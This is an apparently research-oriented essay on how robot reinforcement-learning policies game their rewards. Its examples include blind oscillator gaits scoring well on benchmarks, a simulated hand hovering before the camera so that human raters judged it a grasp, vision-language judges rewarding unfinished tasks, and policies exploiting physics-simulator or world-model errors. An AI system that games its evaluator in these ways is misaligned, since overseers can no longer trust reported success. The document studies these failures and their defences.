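$$q_i^{\text{des}}(t) = a_i \sin\left(\theta_i(t) + \varphi_i\right) + b_i.$$

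Each joint has a fixed amplitude $a_i$, offset $b_i$ and phase shift $\varphi_i$. The phase $\theta_i$ advances at one speed while the sine is positive and at another otherwise, and all joints share these two speeds. No term depends on the robot's state, so a computer can work out every target before the robot moves. A search algorithm tuned the dozen or so numbers using only the total score of each episode.

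The competing algorithms were SAC, PPO and DDPG, which use deep reinforcement learning, and ARS, a simple random search over linear policies. Each had ten training runs of a million steps, and the table gives the mean scores.

| Task | SAC | PPO | DDPG | ARS | Oscillators | Oscillators, triple budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,514 | 796 | 265 | 1,241 | 1,235 | 2,130 |
| HalfCheetah | 10,538 | 1,770 | 11,267 | 2,195 | 2,400 | 4,003 |
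| Hopper | 4,039 | 1,817 | 1,240 | 2,538 | 1,241 | 2,056 |
| Swimmer | 240 | 334 | 25 | 267 | 356 | 357 |
| Walker2d | 3,192 | 1,817 | 563 | 444 | 1,508 | 2,500 |

(The PPO entries for Hopper and Walker2d are identical down to the standard error, which looks like a copying slip.)

The oscillators scored highest on the swimmer. SAC clearly beat them on the other four tasks, though they beat PPO on two of those, the ant and the cheetah. If the oscillators' walker stayed up for the full 1,000 steps, 1,000 of its 1,508 points were the bonus for not falling, and the other 508 or so correspond to about 4 metres in 8 seconds. On the same assumption, SAC's walker covered more than 17 metres. Oscillators can keep a two-legged figure upright and moving without sensor input, which is surprising, but the figure walks slowly.

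Raffin and colleagues next disturbed a single sensor by adding noise to its signal or by fixing it at zero or at a large constant. SAC's performance fell quickly. PPO and ARS declined less, and the oscillators, which use no sensors, scored as before. When they retrained SAC with noise on that sensor, it learned to ignore the reading and largely kept its score. The original SAC policy therefore depended on a reading it did not need, so a policy's sensitivity to a sensor is poor evidence that the task requires that sensor. Random pushes of 5 newtons, about 50 per episode, did reduce the oscillators' performance.

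The last trial used a real four-legged robot the size of a cat, with springs in its joints. SAC and the oscillators both trained in simulation, where SAC reached 0.81 metres per second and the oscillators 0.55. On the real robot, the oscillators reached 0.36 metres per second, the fastest walk yet recorded for that machine, and SAC reached 0.04. SAC had learned rapidly changing commands that the motors could not follow well. Raffin and colleagues had withheld the usual aids, such as randomised physics and a reward tuned for smoothness, so the result is weak evidence of how well a policy trained with them would walk.

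Raffin and colleagues say that the oscillators cannot recover from a fall, adapt to changing conditions or steer towards a goal. The oscillators also rely on some feedback, since a low-level controller compares each target angle with the measured one and computes a torque from the difference. Raffin and colleagues count this controller as part of the robot, as most real motors come with such an interface.

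In *A Pontryagin Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, Eberhard, Vernade and Muehlebach (2024) controlled the ant and the cheetah without any sensor readings. They learned a fixed list of torques for each body, one set per time step, and the list scored about as well as SAC despite random shifts in the starting state. They also recorded the actions of a trained SAC policy and replayed them blindly in new episodes, so that any loss could come only from a different start. The main experiment lasted 100 steps, a tenth of the standard episode, but their method also worked over 200 and 300. They attribute this to the stability of the ant and cheetah along the paths followed in training, which keeps errors from building up.

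### Whether current training still permits it

Recent papers still use the old tasks. *CFG-Policy* (October 2026) evaluates a new method on the same versions of the walker, hopper, ant and cheetah that Raffin and colleagues used. The hopper, cheetah and ant experiments in *Demonstration-Guided Continual Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Environments* (2025) start every episode from one fixed state and last at most 100 steps. The target speed varies between tasks, but if the simulator is deterministic, replaying a recorded sequence of actions would be enough for any single task. Similar choices appear in work on animals. In *A latent control model for realistic rodent motion* (2026), a simulated rat learns to run at a fixed speed across a flat arena, always starting from the same neutral pose.

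*Reinforcement Learning on Cost-Constrained Quadrupedal Hardware* (2026) describes the clearest recent case of a learned rhythm. The researchers used PPO and a standard walking reward to train a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step. The network had no built-in oscillator but learned to act as one. On the real robot, its memory generated a trot-like gait that continued without confirmation from the sensors. Readings from the inertial sensor, which measures tilt and rotation, adjusted the gait for balance and on slopes. The researchers compare this to the spinal circuits of vertebrates, which can often maintain a gait after losing sensory input. This is less extreme than replaying a stored trajectory, because the policy still used feedback where it helped.

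Newer task collections make pure replay harder. *MuJoCo Playground* (2025) includes tasks in which robots must follow changing joystick commands, cross rough terrain or get up from the ground, and replaying a single recording cannot track changing commands. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025) adds disturbances to the observations, actions, rewards and physics of the standard tasks. Researchers have to choose these options, though, and a policy trained in one unchanging simulator still tends to overfit to it. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that PPO's training scores kept rising while its scores under altered mass, friction or gravity stayed lower.

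### When a blind gait is the right answer

A fixed gait is a legitimate solution if the robot will work under the conditions in which the gait succeeds. Eberhard and colleagues point out that it requires no sensors, can run faster because there are no readings to wait for, and is easier to learn because it needs only one action per time step instead of one for every possible state. They consider it viable when disturbances are small and the body is stable, but hopeless for balancing an upright pendulum.

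The benefit of sensor feedback to a walking robot depends on the ground. In *SENSE-STEP* (2026), feedback made a soft four-legged robot 17% faster on flat ground and 56% faster on a five-degree slope. *Closing the Loop on the Poppy Humanoid* (2026) tested a small real humanoid in an office. Playing back a recorded walk succeeded in 62% of trials, and using the sensors to correct that walk raised the success rate to 78%. A designer might accept a 62% success rate for a demonstration, but hardly for a robot that works near people.

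Replaying a policy's recorded actions without sensor input is an easy way to check whether a task required feedback. *Autonomous Droplet Navigation via Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a policy that steers a droplet along an L-shaped path this way. The replay followed the original run along the straight section but stopped at the corner, so the policy had not just memorised its commands. In an experiment on controlling a water or air flow, *Privileged observations enable rapid and reliable policy discovery* (2025) found that blind replay matched the policy's average performance. The paper warns that this does not prove feedback irrelevant, because the experimenters had carefully matched and stabilised the conditions. Flow readings had also helped the policy discover those actions.

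A successful replay is a more serious problem for a benchmark, because researchers treat a high walking score as evidence that an algorithm has learned to control a body. The oscillators got nearly half of SAC's score on the walker without observing it. The reward formula describes walking well enough here, but the fault lies in other parts of the specification, namely the starting states and the simulator's lack of disturbances. Reporting a blind controller's score beside the others would at least show how much of a result can be achieved without sensing.

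Many engineers now combine the two approaches on purpose. The two-legged football robot in *Reinforcement Learning Enabled Adaptive Multi-Task Control for Bipedal Soccer Robots* (2026) uses a fixed oscillator for its basic gait and a learned policy for corrections. *Robust Humanoid Walking on Compliant and Uneven Terrain with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares a humanoid policy that follows a fixed clock with one that can speed the clock up or slow it down. In simulation, the policy with the adjustable clock did better on the more uneven ground. The researchers did not test that policy on the real robot because its less predictable movements would have required extra safety measures.

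## Grasps that only look successful to the evaluator

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about joint work with DeepMind, describes a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object but instead hovered between it and the camera. People scored the hand from video alone, whereas the simulator scores the walking tasks and records the robot's exact position.

### How a reward model learns from comparisons

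Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), set out the training method. People watch pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and pick the clip that comes closer to the goal. The reward model $\hat r$ assigns a number to each observation and action, and learns to predict their choices. Meanwhile the policy trains on the rewards that $\hat r$ predicts, and its latest behaviour supplies the next clips. For two clips $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

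$$\hat P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}, \qquad R_i = \sum_t \hat r(o_t^i, a_t^i),$$

where $o_t^i$ and $a_t^i$ are the observation and action at step $t$ of clip $i$. If the two sums are equal, the prediction is 50%. If $R_1$ is larger by 2, it is 88%. Training minimises

$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum_{(\sigma^1,\sigma^2,\mu)} \left[\mu(1)\log \hat P(\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2) + \mu(2)\log \hat P(\sigma^2\succ\sigma^1)\right].$$

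Here $\mu$ is 1 for the clip the person preferred and 0 for the other, or ½ for each if the person called them equal.

The method works well when people can see what matters. On eight simulated robotics tasks, it nearly matched reinforcement learning on the true reward with 700 comparisons. A one-legged hopper learned to backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. The researchers then spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, and OpenAI describes the resulting flip as much less elegant.

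### Why one camera view was enough

A camera image does not record depth. In the simplest model of a camera, a point $X$ metres to the side, $Y$ metres up and $Z$ metres away appears at the image position $(fX/Z,\ fY/Z)$, where $f$ is the focal length. Doubling all three distances leaves that position unchanged. A gripper 1 metre from the camera and 10 cm to the side therefore covers, in the image, an object 2 metres away and 20 cm to the side, even though the two are about a metre apart. The gripper also looks twice as large as it would beside the object, but this reveals the gap only to a viewer who knows how large the gripper should look.

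If the judges cannot tell hovering from grasping and choose each half the time, the loss is lowest when $R_1 = R_2$, so the reward model gives both behaviours the same reward. Hovering needs no contact and no control of the fingers, so the policy will probably find it first. More comparisons from the same camera would not break the tie. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, but this covers occasional mistakes and not an illusion that misleads every judge in the same way.

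As another safeguard, their method keeps collecting comparisons while the policy learns. When they collected comparisons only at the start, an agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without scoring, which led to extremely long volleys. New comparisons let people mark down a new trick, provided they can recognise it. They could not recognise the trick with the hovering gripper, so further comparisons did not help.

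OpenAI addressed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. The lines changed the view on which people based their answers, which was the faulty part of the specification, and left the learning algorithm as it was. The post describes them as a solution to "this particular problem" and gives no figures for how often the robot hovered before or after. A second camera at the side would presumably have exposed the gap too.

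### A judge that rewarded an unfinished task

Human judgement is slow. The contractors in the 2017 experiments took three to five seconds per comparison and made hundreds or thousands of comparisons for each task. Many researchers now use a vision-language model instead, a network that takes images and text as input and produces text, to check from a video whether the robot has completed the task.

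*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a policy's only reward is a model's judgement of whether the task is complete. In the simulated task, Assemble-Nut, an arm has to pick up a nut and place it on a peg. At every step, Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model with about eight billion parameters, received frames from the attempt so far and a one-sentence task description, and answered 1 for complete or 0 for incomplete. The policy first learned by imitating demonstrations, then improved by trial and error. Over five training runs, the predicted reward rose while true success stayed at zero. The model often answered 1 when the arm had only picked up the nut.

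This was hard to predict from the model's error rate on recorded video. On clips cut from three demonstrations, the model accepted 5.3% of those in which the nut was not yet on the peg. These errors matter more than they would if they fell at random, because training pushes the policy towards the states that produce them. The model accepted only 0.6% of the clips in which the nut was on the peg, so on this evidence finishing the task was less likely to earn a reward than leaving it unfinished.

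### Rewriting the instruction

Gumbsch and colleagues left the model unchanged and searched for a better instruction, a method they call Demo2Reward. They cut each demonstration into clips that start at the beginning and end at successive moments, and a person labels each moment as finished or unfinished. A second vision-language model receives the current instruction, its error rates and some misjudged clips, and proposes a new wording. The search keeps the new wording if it scores higher on

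$$\widehat{\mathcal{O}}(p) = \text{TNR}(p) + 0.01\,\text{TPR}(p),$$

where $p$ is the instruction, TNR is the share of unfinished clips that the model rejects and TPR is the share of finished clips that it accepts. The small weight on the second term makes false positives far more costly than missed successes. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) gives experimental support for this choice, having found that false positives do more damage to learning than false negatives. A missed success withholds a reward that the policy may earn next time, whereas a false positive gives it something wrong to pursue.

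The objective is flawed because an instruction that makes the model answer 0 to everything scores 1.00 out of a possible 1.01. Searches that reached such an instruction rarely recovered, so Gumbsch and colleagues ran ten searches of 100 steps each and kept the best result. The table gives the share of clips that the model accepted as complete.

| Task | Finished clips, before | Finished clips, after | Unfinished clips, before | Unfinished clips, after |
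|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assemble-Nut | 0.6% | 14.9% | 5.3% | 0% |
| Stick-Pull | 0% | 41.3% | 0% | 0% |
| PickPlace-Can | 100% | 68.8% | 26.1% | 0% |
| NutAssembly-Square | 33.3% | 6.7% | 1.4% | 0% |

The new instructions eliminated false positives on all four tasks, but they were tested on the same clips that the search used to choose the wording. Those clips all come from successful demonstrations, so they contain none of the odd states that a policy reaches when it trains against the model.

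The policies provide better evidence. For most of their experiments, Gumbsch and colleagues queried the model only once, at the end of each attempt, because querying it at every step takes a lot of computation. This also gives the policy fewer chances to collect false rewards than in the first Assemble-Nut experiment, so the results cannot be compared directly. On four simulated tasks, including Assemble-Nut, the new instructions raised success rates by up to 40% and beat every other vision-language reward they tried. Even policies trained on the true reward peaked at about 60 to 80%.

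They also trained a real arm to put a lid on a pot. After around 100 attempts, its success rate was 20% higher with the new instruction than with the original, and about as high as with what they call the ground-truth reward. That reward was itself a proxy, since it checked only whether the gripper had come within a few centimetres of a target position and did not check the lid.

Some of the new instructions are strange. Under one, the model should accept a mug as correctly placed only if a small green dot is visible near the coffee machine's spout. Under another, it should accept a closed box only if the box is off the table. A third describes a blue stick as red. Gumbsch and colleagues suggest that such wording fits the way the model perceives the scene, but they acknowledge that the instructions could overfit to the few demonstrations if the visual conditions change. The search may also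 have found shortcuts of its own, which a policy could then learn to exploit.

In this experiment, neither using a larger version of the model, with 32 billion parameters, nor asking for written reasoning improved the judgments, and both sometimes made them worse. A more capable judge might still need less help, but the experiment did not test the largest commercial models.

Lee and colleagues trained the same eight-billion-parameter model on a large collection of robot videos to score attempts from 1 to 5. They reported that policies learned successfully from the resulting model, RoboReward. In their own experiments, Gumbsch and colleagues obtained no useful policies with it, whether they used the original scores, rescaled them or converted them to a yes or no. They suspect that a model trained on real robots transfers poorly to simulated ones.

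### Accepting only a confident "yes"

A designer can also reduce false positives by requiring more confidence from the judge. *VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) did this with a judge that selects training examples. The robot first attempted five kinds of real-world task, such as stacking blocks and scooping peanuts into a bowl. A world model, a network that predicts video of what will happen after each action, then generated 500 more attempts per task. The judge picked out the successful ones, and the robot's vision-language-action model trained on these and the real successes.

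The judge was a four-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, which Guo and colleagues had trained further on real attempts with human success labels. It still output "yes" too often when prompted for a plain yes or no, so they accepted an attempt only if the model's probability for "yes" exceeded 0.8. They compared the two rules on 40 attempts they had labelled by hand.

| Human label | Plain answer: success | Plain answer: failure | Threshold 0.8: success | Threshold 0.8: failure |
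|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success (22 attempts) | 15 | 7 | 10 | 12 |
| Failure (18 attempts) | 8 | 10 | 2 | 16 |

The threshold cut false positives from 8 to 2 and true positives from 15 to 10. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 25 correct judgements to 26, but the share of accepted attempts that had really succeeded rose from 65% (15 of 23) to 83% (10 of 12). That share matters most when a robot will imitate whatever the judge accepts. Losing a third of the true successes matters little if the world model can generate more, unless the lost ones are mostly of one kind, such as successes that look unusual. The sample had only 18 failures, so the false-positive rate under the threshold could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 35%.

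After two rounds, the robot's average success rate had risen from 46% to 87%, compared with 75% when it imitated only its real successes. Guo and colleagues did not train a policy without the threshold, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from the threshold. They had also corrected the world model, which tended to predict success for interactions that fail in reality. Each round selects attempts that the judge accepts, including any it accepts wrongly, but two rounds give the policy far less opportunity to exploit the judge's errors than the thousands of updates in ordinary reinforcement learning.

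A threshold that works well for one judge may not work for another. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) trained a success classifier on ten demonstrations and set the threshold at 0.9, which suited those ten, but lowered it to 0.5 after almost none of the policy's own attempts passed. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* proposes a more principled rule, which sets the threshold from the scores of known matches between videos and instructions so that at least a chosen share of true matches will pass. It also gives the policy the reward only once, so staying in a state that the judge wrongly accepts brings no extra reward. However, the threshold rule does not limit how often false matches pass.

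Knowledge of the task can catch errors that a threshold would miss. In an example from *RM-VLM* (2026), an agent in a grid world has to reach a red object, and every object has both a colour and a shape. The vision-language model reports "red" but no shape, which is impossible. A system that trusted the report would declare the task complete. *RM-VLM* keeps a probability for each stage of the task and weighs the report against the model's known error rates, which leaves a 94% probability that the agent has not reached a red object. This works because the false report contradicts the rules of the grid world, but a gripper hovering in front of an object produces no such contradiction.

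### Training on failures

A judge that outputs only yes or no gives a sparse reward, the kind from which the Lego arm learned nothing. Progress models instead score every moment of an attempt, usually between 0 and 1. These scores give the policy more to learn from, but also more opportunities to earn reward without finishing the task.

Most robot datasets contain mainly successful demonstrations, so a model trained on them to estimate progress may never have seen a failure. RoboReward created negative examples by cutting successful recordings short. Robometer, by Liang and colleagues, learns from comparisons that include imperfect attempts. *DenseReward* (Fang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) objects that a shortened success contains no missed grasp or dropped object, and produces such events in a simulator by offsetting the grasp target so that the gripper closes on air, turning off collision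 avoidance, or twisting the arm while it carries an object. The progress label rises until the mishap and then declines.

Adding these failures to the training data reduced DenseReward's average error on recorded attempts from 0.131 to 0.081. On the same test, the eight-billion-parameter RoboReward had an error of 0.230 and Robometer had an error of 0.366. The comparison favours DenseReward, because the test recordings come from the same collection as its training data and follow its labelling scheme. On the recordings from real robots, its error was 0.259, still the lowest of the models tested.

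None of this rules out a policy exploiting the model, and the reinforcement learning experiments do not either, because Fang and colleagues kept a true completion signal in all of them. In simulation, they scaled the model's scores so that perfect scores throughout an episode add up to at most 1, the same as the reward for finishing. A policy that got perfect scores without completing the task would therefore receive no more reward than one that completed it. On a real arm, adding the progress scores raised success from 6 to 8 out of 10 trials at stacking cups, and from 4 to 7 at putting a ball in a basket.

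They used the model without a completion signal in just one test, in which it chose the best of 28 small movements at each step. On average, it brought the gripper closer to the object than RoboReward did, though not when the object was a can. The test measured only how close the gripper came, so a gripper that hovered beside the object would have scored well.

### Withholding reward when the match is uncertain

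Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RARM*, measure progress against a single successful demonstration. Their model compares the robot's last five frames with every part of the demonstration and finds the best match, clip $j$, with similarity $g_j$. If that clip lies a fraction $\pi_j$ of the way through the demonstration, the progress estimate at time $t$ is

$$p_t = \begin{cases} \pi_j & \text{if } g_j \ge \delta_j \text{ and } \pi_j > p_{t-1},\\ p_{t-1} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

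The threshold $\delta_j$ comes from comparing the demonstration with itself. The robot earns 1 whenever $p_t$ rises and 0 otherwise, so it gains nothing by staying in a state that looks good or returning to it. However, a robot that advances in ten small steps earns 10, while one that covers the same distance in a single jump earns 1.

Yang and colleagues compared the models on two recordings of cloth folding, one a success and one a failure, and counted a point each time a model's estimate reached a new high. RARM gave the failed attempt half as many points as the successful one. Robometer gave it 0.88 times as many, and GVL, which asks a vision-language model for a completion percentage, gave it 0.97 times as many. When they removed RARM's confidence threshold, the failure received about 1.89 times as many points as the success, though this large effect comes from a single pair of recordings.

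The policies they trained on a real two-armed robot are stronger evidence. After 90 training attempts, they tested each policy 30 times.

| Task | Success-only reward | Robometer | RARM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a drawer | 23 | 20 | 29 |
| Picking up an eraser | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Handing an object over | 14 | 5 | 23 |
| Folding clothes | 7 | 9 | 25 |

Robometer did worse than the plain success reward at handing an object over, which Yang and colleagues attribute to unreliable progress estimates. They do not show whether the policy had learned to exploit those estimates or merely received confusing feedback. In their simulated experiments, every method had access to the true success signal, so the results do not show how RARM would perform without it. They note that RARM may miss small details of contact or grip that a colour camera cannot capture. The hovering gripper looked successful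 because its evaluator missed the same kind of detail.

### Recognising the stage of a task

Labelling progress by elapsed time gives inconsistent labels when attempts vary in length. In *SARM*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that a fully flattened T-shirt could receive any label from 0.2 to 0.8, depending on how long the flattening had taken. They had people mark where each stage of the folding began and ended, and gave each stage a fixed share of the scale based on its average duration. If the first stage takes up 10% of the scale and the second 40%, a robot halfway through the second is at 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.3, however long it took to get there. Their model first predicts the stage, then the progress within it.

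A model can be accurate on demonstrations and still miss failures in a robot's own attempts. During training, they played some recordings partly backwards to imitate setbacks. A version trained without this step had a slightly lower error on unseen demonstrations than the full model (0.008 against 0.009), but on a robot's own attempts it correctly classified only 9 of 12 failures, while the full model classified all 12 correctly.

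In SARM's best-known result, Chen and colleagues used the model to weight demonstrations, so that behaviour cloning gave more weight to segments in which the score rose. The resulting policy folded a crumpled T-shirt in 67% of trials, whereas ordinary cloning never succeeded. A wrong score can still give a bad segment too much weight, but the policy learns only from recorded demonstrations and is not optimised against the model, so it cannot discover new behaviour that the model overrates.

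The shaping theorem protects Robo-Dopamine against an optimising policy because its progress estimate serves only as a potential. The estimate can be wrong. On Yang and colleagues' two cloth-folding recordings, it gave the failure 84% as many points as the success. Such errors do not change which policy is best, but errors in the base reward can. On a real robot, a person or a system still has to judge whether the shirt is folded. If a vision-language model judges this from a single camera, the policy can again earn its reward by making the shirt look folded when it is not.

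## Policies that exploit errors in simulated physics

Even with a sound reward and a reliable judge, a policy can succeed in training through movements that work only because of errors in the simulated physics. The walker that hooked its legs together is a well-known example. In the clip that Krakovna and colleagues reproduce from Code Bullet's *AI Learns to Walk* (2019), a roughly human figure made of blocks slides across the screen on its side, with its legs folded into a W shape beneath it.

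Evolutionary algorithms copy candidate designs or controllers with random changes and keep the ones that score best. Researchers who use them have long told each other stories about surprising results. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 of these anecdotes, chosen from 90 submissions. One category, "unintended debugging", covers cases in which evolution finds and exploits a bug that nobody knew about. For example, an engineer might score walking controllers by how far the robot travels before it falls. If the simulator miscalculates some contact with the ground in a way that propels the robot, the controllers that trigger the error will travel farthest and leave the most copies. Researchers usually fix such bugs without publishing them, so nobody knows how often this happens.

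### Randomised physics

The usual defence is domain randomisation. At the start of each episode, the simulator draws new values for quantities such as friction, mass and motor strength, and the policy trains on the average result:

$$J_{\text{rand}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p}\left[J_\xi(\pi)\right].$$

Here $\xi$ is one set of simulator parameter values, $p$ is the distribution they come from, and $J_\xi(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ in a simulator with those values. Suppose a normal walk has a return of 8 at any friction, while a sliding trick has a return of 10 in the 20% of episodes with the lowest friction and 0 in the rest. In a simulator fixed at low friction, the trick has the higher return. With randomised friction, its average return is only 0.2 × 10 = 2, so the normal walk does better.

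Randomisation does not protect against an error that every version of the simulator shares. If the trick relies on a fault in the collision-detection code, it earns a reward of 10 at any friction. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) mentions another common remedy, system identification, which means estimating the simulator's values from measurements of the real robot. Like randomisation, it changes the numbers in the equations but not the equations themselves.

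Engineers have no satisfactory equations for simulating some objects. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026) give the examples of a bag of gravel, the pull-tab on a pressurised can and a T-shirt that a robot has to fold. They instead train policies in a world model learned from recordings of the real robot. Engineers then don't have to write down the physics, but the model can be wrong wherever the recordings are sparse, and nobody can list its errors in advance.

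### A box that jumped into the hand

In their hardest task, a Unitree G1 humanoid robot had to grasp a box by its flexible handle and lift it above the table. The world model first learned from 16.5 hours of "play", meaning unstructured movement recorded on the real robot. A reward model, trained on human labels, scored each predicted image by whether it looked like part of a demonstration of the task. The policy did not imitate any demonstrations and learned entirely inside the world model, in a loop:

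1. An episode starts from 32 recorded frames.
2. The policy slightly changes the target positions of the robot's joints, by at most 0.02 radians per step, and the world model generates the next image.
3. The reward model scores that image, which then becomes part of the input for the next prediction. This continues for 64 steps, or 6.4 seconds, with no real image to correct the predictions.
4. A smaller network estimates how slight changes to the actions would have changed the score, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy accordingly.

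Nothing in this loop distinguishes lifting a box from producing images of a lifted box. In one rollout, the policy moved the hand into a lifting pose and the box jumped into its grasp. In another, the hand stayed at a distance and the box moved towards it, as though drawn by what Amigo and colleagues call an "invisible force". The jump probably occurred because a hand in a lifting pose was usually holding the box in the recordings, so the world model had few examples of an empty hand in that pose. Once a movement triggered such an error and received a high score, each update made that movement more likely. The smaller network also trained on the world model's output, so it would have learned the same false physics.

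Amigo and colleagues used these exploits to identify missing training data. They ran the exploiting policy on the real robot hand and recorded what happened, then retrained the world model on all the recordings, old and new. They did this seven times, adding between 0.19 and 1 hour of data each time and 4.4 hours in total. People also explored the world model, using a headset and motion sensors, to look for situations it predicted badly. A policy is better suited to finding the errors that raise the score, because training drives it towards them.

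After retraining, the world model no longer showed the box jumping or sliding into the hand. On the real robot, the final policy lifted the box in 8 of 10 attempts, compared with 7 for a policy cloned from demonstrations and 1 for a policy trained with PPO in the same world model. The difference between 8 and 7 is not meaningful with so few attempts. The only evidence for the repair is images from before and after it, without success rates for both versions of the world model, so it is unclear how many of the 8 successes depended on the repair.

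A policy trained only inside the smaller network never lifted the box. Amigo and colleagues had each network make eight predictions for the same actions and calculated the ratio of the variation among the predictions to their error. The ratio was 0.275 for the smaller network and 0.665 for the large world model. The smaller network's predictions therefore often agreed with one another when they were wrong, and an engineer who relied on disagreement to detect errors would have missed many of them.

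### Why imperfect models are exploitable

Each round of retraining removes exploits that a policy has already found. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a mathematical reason to expect others. Its definition resembles Skalse and colleagues' definition of a hackable proxy, but it keeps the reward fixed and compares two versions of the physics. Let $T$ be the real physics and $T'$ the model's, each a rule that gives the probability of every next state after an action. The pair is exploitable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

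$$J_{T}(\pi) > J_{T}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{T'}(\pi') > J_{T'}(\pi).$$

For the humanoid, $\pi$ might be a policy that grasps the handle, and $\pi'$ one that only moves the hand into a lifting pose. $\pi'$ scores higher in the faulty world model, even though $\pi$ does better on the real robot.

The main theorem applies to any set of policies that has volume, such as the set of all policies that may act at random. On such a set, two versions of the physics are exploitable unless the policies rank the same under both versions or all have the same return under one of them. Skalse and colleagues' proof for rewards does not apply to physics, because it relies on the return being a weighted sum of the rewards. Transition probabilities affect the return in a more complicated way, since changing one also changes which states the robot reaches later.

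The new proof is based on how the return changes with the policy. At any policy, there is a direction in which the return under the real physics rises fastest, and a direction in which the return under the model does. If these directions differ, some small change to the policy raises the return in the model and lowers it in reality, which gives the two policies that the definition requires. If the directions agree throughout some small region, all policies must rank in the same order under both versions of the physics. This follows because the return is a ratio of polynomials in the policy's action probabilities, and the behaviour of such a function in a small region determines its behaviour everywhere.

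Restricting the set to near-best or nearly deterministic policies does not help here either. Skalse and colleagues reported that a useful unhackable proxy reward always exists for a finite set of policies, but according to the new paper, the same conditions do not guarantee a useful unexploitable model. The paper also adds a missing condition to their result, which fails when the policies' visit counts all lie on one line. This is always the case with only two policies, because a proxy that scores them differently either copies the true ranking or reverses it.

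The definition is as strict as the one for rewards, so the theorem doesn't imply that every world model will ruin the policies trained in it.

### The safe horizon

To separate serious reversals from trivial ones, the paper introduces a tolerance $\varepsilon$. A pair is $\varepsilon$-exploitable only if the real physics prefers $\pi$ by more than $\varepsilon$ and the model prefers $\pi'$ by more than $\varepsilon$. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let $h = 1/(1-\gamma)$ be the effective horizon, roughly the number of future steps that count towards the return. The model's error $\delta$ is the largest share of probability that it assigns to the wrong next states, over all states and actions. No reversal can then exceed the tolerance as long as

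$$h \le H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

The proof uses an example with two states, which fits a robot holding a box. The robot earns 1 at every step while it holds the box, and nothing after dropping it, because it cannot pick the box up again. It can use either of two grips. In reality grip A never fails, while grip B drops the box with probability $\delta$ at each step. The model has them the wrong way round. In reality grip A therefore earns $h$ and grip B earns

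$$\frac{h}{1+(h-1)\delta},$$

while the model swaps these two values. With an error of $\delta = 0.01$, the returns are:

| Effective horizon $h$ | Secure grip | Slipping grip | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.17 | 0.83 |
| 11 | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 50.25 | 49.75 |

If the designer tolerates a difference of 1, the formula gives a safe horizon of $(2+\sqrt{400})/2 = 11$ steps, which matches the table. At a horizon of 100, a policy trained in the model would choose the slipping grip and lose half the available reward, even though the model is wrong about only 1% of outcomes at each step. Reducing the error a hundredfold, to 0.0001, extends the safe horizon only from 11 steps to 101.

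The guarantee is hard to use for a model that predicts camera images, because $\delta$ depends on the model's largest error in any situation. If, in even one situation, the model predicts with probability 1 that the box will jump when it would always stay put in reality, $\delta$ equals 1 and the safe horizon shrinks to $1+\varepsilon$, or two steps in this example. The actual harm can be much smaller than the bound allows. In two exploitable three-state examples with an effective horizon of 10, the largest reversals were 0.66 and 4.35, while the formula gave upper bounds of 8.79 and 8.52. The theory also assumes finitely many states and actions, and the paper leaves continuous ones to future work.

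A shorter horizon can create a different problem. Amigo and colleagues also trained a four-legged robot to push a cube into a football goal, with a reward of 1 for images that resembled the demonstrations and 10 for images of the cube in the goal. When episodes lasted 64 steps, PPO learned to approach the cube and back away repeatedly, collecting the rewards of 1. They had to double the episode length to get a PPO policy worth running on the robot.

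### Shorter predictions and smaller rewards

Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WoVR*, use reinforcement learning inside a world model to improve a vision-language-action model that has learned from demonstrations. The world model is built on a video generator with about five billion parameters. To shorten its predictions without shortening the task, they start some of the imagined attempts from recorded frames just before the point where the original policy tends to fail. The world model then does not have to predict the whole approach first, so its errors have less time to build up before that point.

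They also update the world model once during training. It first learns from 1,500 attempts by the original policy, and later from 1,000 more by the partly trained policy. This resembles the repair of the humanoid's world model, except that they don't look specifically for exploits.

Most of the tests used LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of manipulation tasks, with its simulator used in place of the real world. The policy was first trained on one demonstration per task. Further training raised its average success rate from 40.5% to 69.5%, while WMPO, an earlier method that keeps its world model fixed, reached 50.9% with the same number of attempts in the benchmark. On a real Franka arm, success on three tasks rose from 51.1% to 80.0%. On the AgileX Piper, a less precise arm, it rose only from 15.5% to 28.9%.

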